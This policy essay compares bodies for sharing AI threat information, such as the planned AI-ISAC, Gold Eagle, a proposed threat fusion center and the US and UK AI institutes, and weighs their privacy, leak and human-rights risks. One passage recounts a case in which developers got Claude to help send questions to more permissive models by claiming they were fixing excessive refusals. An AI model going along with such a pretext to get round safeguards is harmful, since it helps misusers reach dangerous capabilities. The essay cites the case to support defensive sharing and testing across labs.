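An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organisation through which companies in one sector, such as banking or healthcare, warn each other about security threats. Most are non-profits that charge their members fees. *Winning the Race* (July 2025), the White House's AI Action Plan, called for a new ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to establish it.

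The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described its progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Some in the industry doubt that it is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's center, argues for using existing ISACs in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

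That argument is strong for hacking. A hospital that receives a malicious domain from its usual center can block it without knowing whether the hackers used Claude. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that "phishing is still phishing" may prove true even when AI does it. A lab can also already report security incidents and flaws in AI systems to CISA. In January 2025, the agency published a playbook that explains how its partner companies can do this voluntarily and what CISA does with the information (CISA, 2025).

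In the meantime, the government has opened a different clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the Treasury runs with help from CISA, the Defense Department and others. It resulted from the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle brings AI developers together with companies that provide essential services. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the clearinghouse receives reports of software flaws found with AI and decides which need fixing first.

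In one earlier case, Anthropic discovered that Chinese-speaking hackers had used Claude to find unknown flaws in a security product. It could have sent a description of the flaws to Gold Eagle, but it would have needed a different recipient for the hackers' names and conversations.

The Department of Homeland Security used to run a council in which companies could discuss incidents with officials and each other, with some protection from liability. Its replacement lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act still protects companies that share technical indicators, but only while Congress keeps renewing it.

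### The threat fusion center

The most detailed proposal is for cases that cybersecurity bodies cannot handle. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secret information, starting with biology. Hersman, a researcher at the research institute GovAI, used to direct the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction.

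She starts from the premise that labs and agencies each lack information the other has, as the chikungunya case later illustrated. She points to the June directive that took Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 offline until 30 June. In her view, the two sides had no shared facts or procedures and improvised the rules.

Companies would send the center patterns of suspicious behaviour, risky prompts and answers, findings about what models can do, and evidence of foreign misuse. They would not send proprietary information or logs that identify users. In return, a few employees with security clearances would get classified intelligence, and their colleagues would get versions with the classified details removed. The center would also test models against threats too sensitive to discuss elsewhere. The government and the companies would share the costs, partly by lending each other staff.

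Hersman also identifies export control law as a barrier, one that rarely comes up in the debate about privacy. These laws restrict the transfer of technical information that could help someone build a weapon. If a company discovers that a user has obtained instructions for making a toxin more stable, and describes those instructions to the wrong recipient, it may itself break the law and could face criminal penalties. Saying nothing is therefore safer for the company. A center with a clear legal mandate could tell companies who may receive such details and how to send them.

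Excluding identifiable logs protects users, but it makes the center less useful, because an agency cannot look up an anonymous virologist's institution and funding. Companies could name the institution but not the scientist, and share anything more only under a court order. In a small field the institution's name may still identify the scientist, so this would work best for military institutes and large universities.

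Hersman hoped the center could be part of the government's response to a June memorandum on national security and AI, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies. That period ended in early October, and no such center appears to exist.

### AI security institutes

The US government already has a body that works closely with labs, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISSI also runs a task force with experts from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and several departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These experts could help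 assess a difficult biology case.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. It tests models and studies criminal misuse, but it is neither a police force nor a regulator.

Either institute could do a lot with information that doesn't identify anyone. In the chikungunya case, developers got Claude to help send questions to more permissive models by telling it they were fixing excessive refusals. Anthropic could give an institute the wording, and the institute could try it on ten other companies' models and warn the companies whose models it worked on. No lab can easily do this for its competitors, and the police would have little reason to.

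But CAISSI's independence is in doubt. Officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

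Closer ties might help CAISI get a quick decision in an emergency. But after the White House directive on Fable 5, a cautious company may prefer to tell the UK government about its failed filters, or to tell no one.

The table compares the designs.

| | Members | What flows in | What flows back | Legal protection | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous abilities | The same, from other members | Contract between members | Members |
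| AI-ISAC (planned) | Not settled; meant to serve critical infrastructure | AI-related security threats | Warnings | The 2015 Act, for technical indicators | Not settled |
| Fusion center (proposed) | AI companies and intelligence agencies | Suspicious patterns, risky prompts, foreign misuse | Classified intelligence, joint assessments | Safe harbour and limits on use, if Congress or the agencies create them | Government and companies |
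| CAISSI | Companies with testing agreements | Early versions of models | Test results | Mainly the agreements | US taxpayers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Companies that cooperate voluntarily | Models and details of safeguards | Test results | Mainly the agreements | UK taxpayers |

None of these bodies would be a good place to report a threat of violence. Hersman would keep her center away from domestic law enforcement, and the others have no officers who could respond in person. Labs would still have to report such threats to the police.

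### Suspicion of lawful users

A permanent channel makes reporting easier, so companies will probably report more people who have done nothing wrong. The name "fusion center" also has an unfortunate history. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American states set up fusion centers to share information about terrorism with the federal government. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee reviewed 610 draft intelligence reports from these centers and found that the Department of Homeland Security had refused to publish 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated privacy or civil liberties.

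Hersman instead models her proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center, which has formal rules for information about Americans. She also limits what companies may send. These rules help only if someone checks that they are followed. An inspector from outside the center could read a random sample of reports every few months, publish the share that should not have been sent, and have those deleted. Reports that lead to no inquiry should also expire after a fixed period, since a false suspicion does more damage the longer it stays on file.

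The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, who is writing the reporting protocol, threatened to use export controls and other powers against uncooperative companies. If labs start searching conversations because of such threats, the Fourth Amendment could apply to those searches, as it did to the railways' drug tests. A protocol that asks only for what labs have already found would be safer for both prosecutors and users.

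### Use of the data for other purposes

Agencies that hold data for one purpose tend to find other uses for it. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database for information about Americans, including people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. If a center collected AI users' conversations about viruses, officials might similarly want to search them to check an immigration application or identify a journalist's source.

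Companies have a similar fear for themselves, so Hersman would bar the government from using the information they share to punish them. The White House task force is moving in the opposite direction. Michael leads its work on reporting, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, leads its work on law enforcement. Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, has said that the commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. A lab that reports an embarrassing failure may therefore be reporting it directly to the official who could bring a case.

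A better rule than complete immunity would prevent regulators from using a company's report itself but let them investigate the same events with their normal powers. Under complete immunity, a company could report its worst negligence to the center and then claim that nobody may use the information. For users, the law should list the permitted purposes, as the Forum's agreement does for companies, and keep evidence out of court if an agency obtained it for any other purpose. A promise in a memorandum would be much weaker, since the next administration could withdraw it.

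### Leaks

A breach at a body that collected every lab's safeguard failures could expose ways to defeat those safeguards, along with the names of people under suspicion. In June 2020, activists published about 270 gigabytes of internal files from American police departments and fusion centers, which a hacker had taken from a company that hosted their websites. The files contained personal information about people the police had never charged.

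Classified systems are harder to break into, but they also keep information from most of the people who could use it. The centre should therefore store as little as possible. Labs could keep the conversations and users' identities, and send only a description of the misuse with a case number that an agency could quote to request more. A hacker who broke into the centre would then find methods but few names. This only works if labs keep the conversations long enough, which they may not do if their retention period is short or the customer stores the data itself.

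### Other governments and companies outside the scheme

Most of these channels would connect companies with the US government. The large American labs have users in nearly every country, so a permanent channel would give that government information about foreign scientists, companies and officials that no other government could get. Hersman expects the United States and Britain to extend their lead in knowledge over most other countries. She proposes links to Britain's institute and later to the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, because a fully international center would take too long to negotiate.

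She is probably right about classified intelligence, but labs can share everything else without waiting for Washington. Anthropic could warn a Ukrainian ministry directly and give the American agencies a copy, so Ukraine would not depend on another government's willingness to forward the warning.

Companies outside a scheme also limit its coverage. xAI does not belong to the Forum, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord. Chinese labs report misuse to their own authorities. A user banned by one company can move to another that shares nothing, or download an open-weight model, which would leave the channel collecting information mostly about people who had not yet moved.

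This is a reason to make joining easy. A small company may not be able to afford an employee with a security clearance, but it could still send reports and receive unclassified warnings. Hersman suggests attracting companies with relief from liability and export controls, which would probably work better than Michael's threats. But no voluntary scheme will attract a company that markets itself on never reporting its users.

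### When the receiving government endangers the user

In 2004, Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities email account information that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao. He had sent foreign media the government's instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison. Yahoo was answering a government request, but a company that refers a user on its own initiative can do the same harm and cannot claim it was forced to.

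A lab should therefore decide in advance which governments it will not contact about which kinds of users, because a reviewer who has just read a frightening message will struggle to make that decision from scratch. Outside human rights experts could help the lab draw up criteria. These should include how the police treat suspects, whether courts are independent, and whether the state punishes people for their politics, religion or sexuality.

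The lab can simply ban the user if nobody's life is in danger. Otherwise, it should first look for a way to prevent the harm without going to the police, such as warning the target or the school. If only the local police can act in time, the lab should send them only what they need. Suppose a student in a country that executes people for leaving their religion tells a chatbot that he no longer believes, and later that he will stab a classmate the next morning. The lab should give the police his name, the classmate's name and the passages about the stabbing, but leave out what he said about his faith.

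Threats against a dictatorship are harder to judge. A bomb in a ministry would also kill its cleaners, but people living under such a government often write furious things they will never act on, and can be tortured or killed for it. A lab should want evidence of real preparation, such as a purchase or a visit to the building, before considering a referral.

Information sent to the FBI can still reach other governments. The FBI passed OpenAI's information about a farmer to the Brazilian authorities, and it could pass another case to a government that the lab would never have contacted. A lab can mark its report as not for forwarding, but the label does not legally bind the agency. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the British government had acted unlawfully when it gave American prosecutors evidence about a suspected Islamic State member without an assurance that he would not face the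 death penalty. The government had not assessed the transfer as data protection law required. A lab could ask for a similar assurance before it shares a user's conversations, unless someone would die because of the delay.

Sharing users' messages with democratic governments can also endanger users. An American agency that receives a foreign student's angry messages about a war might find no threat and still cancel the student's visa. Before labs agree to a permanent channel, they should ask for a written guarantee that this will not happen, and keep the right to stop sharing if it does.
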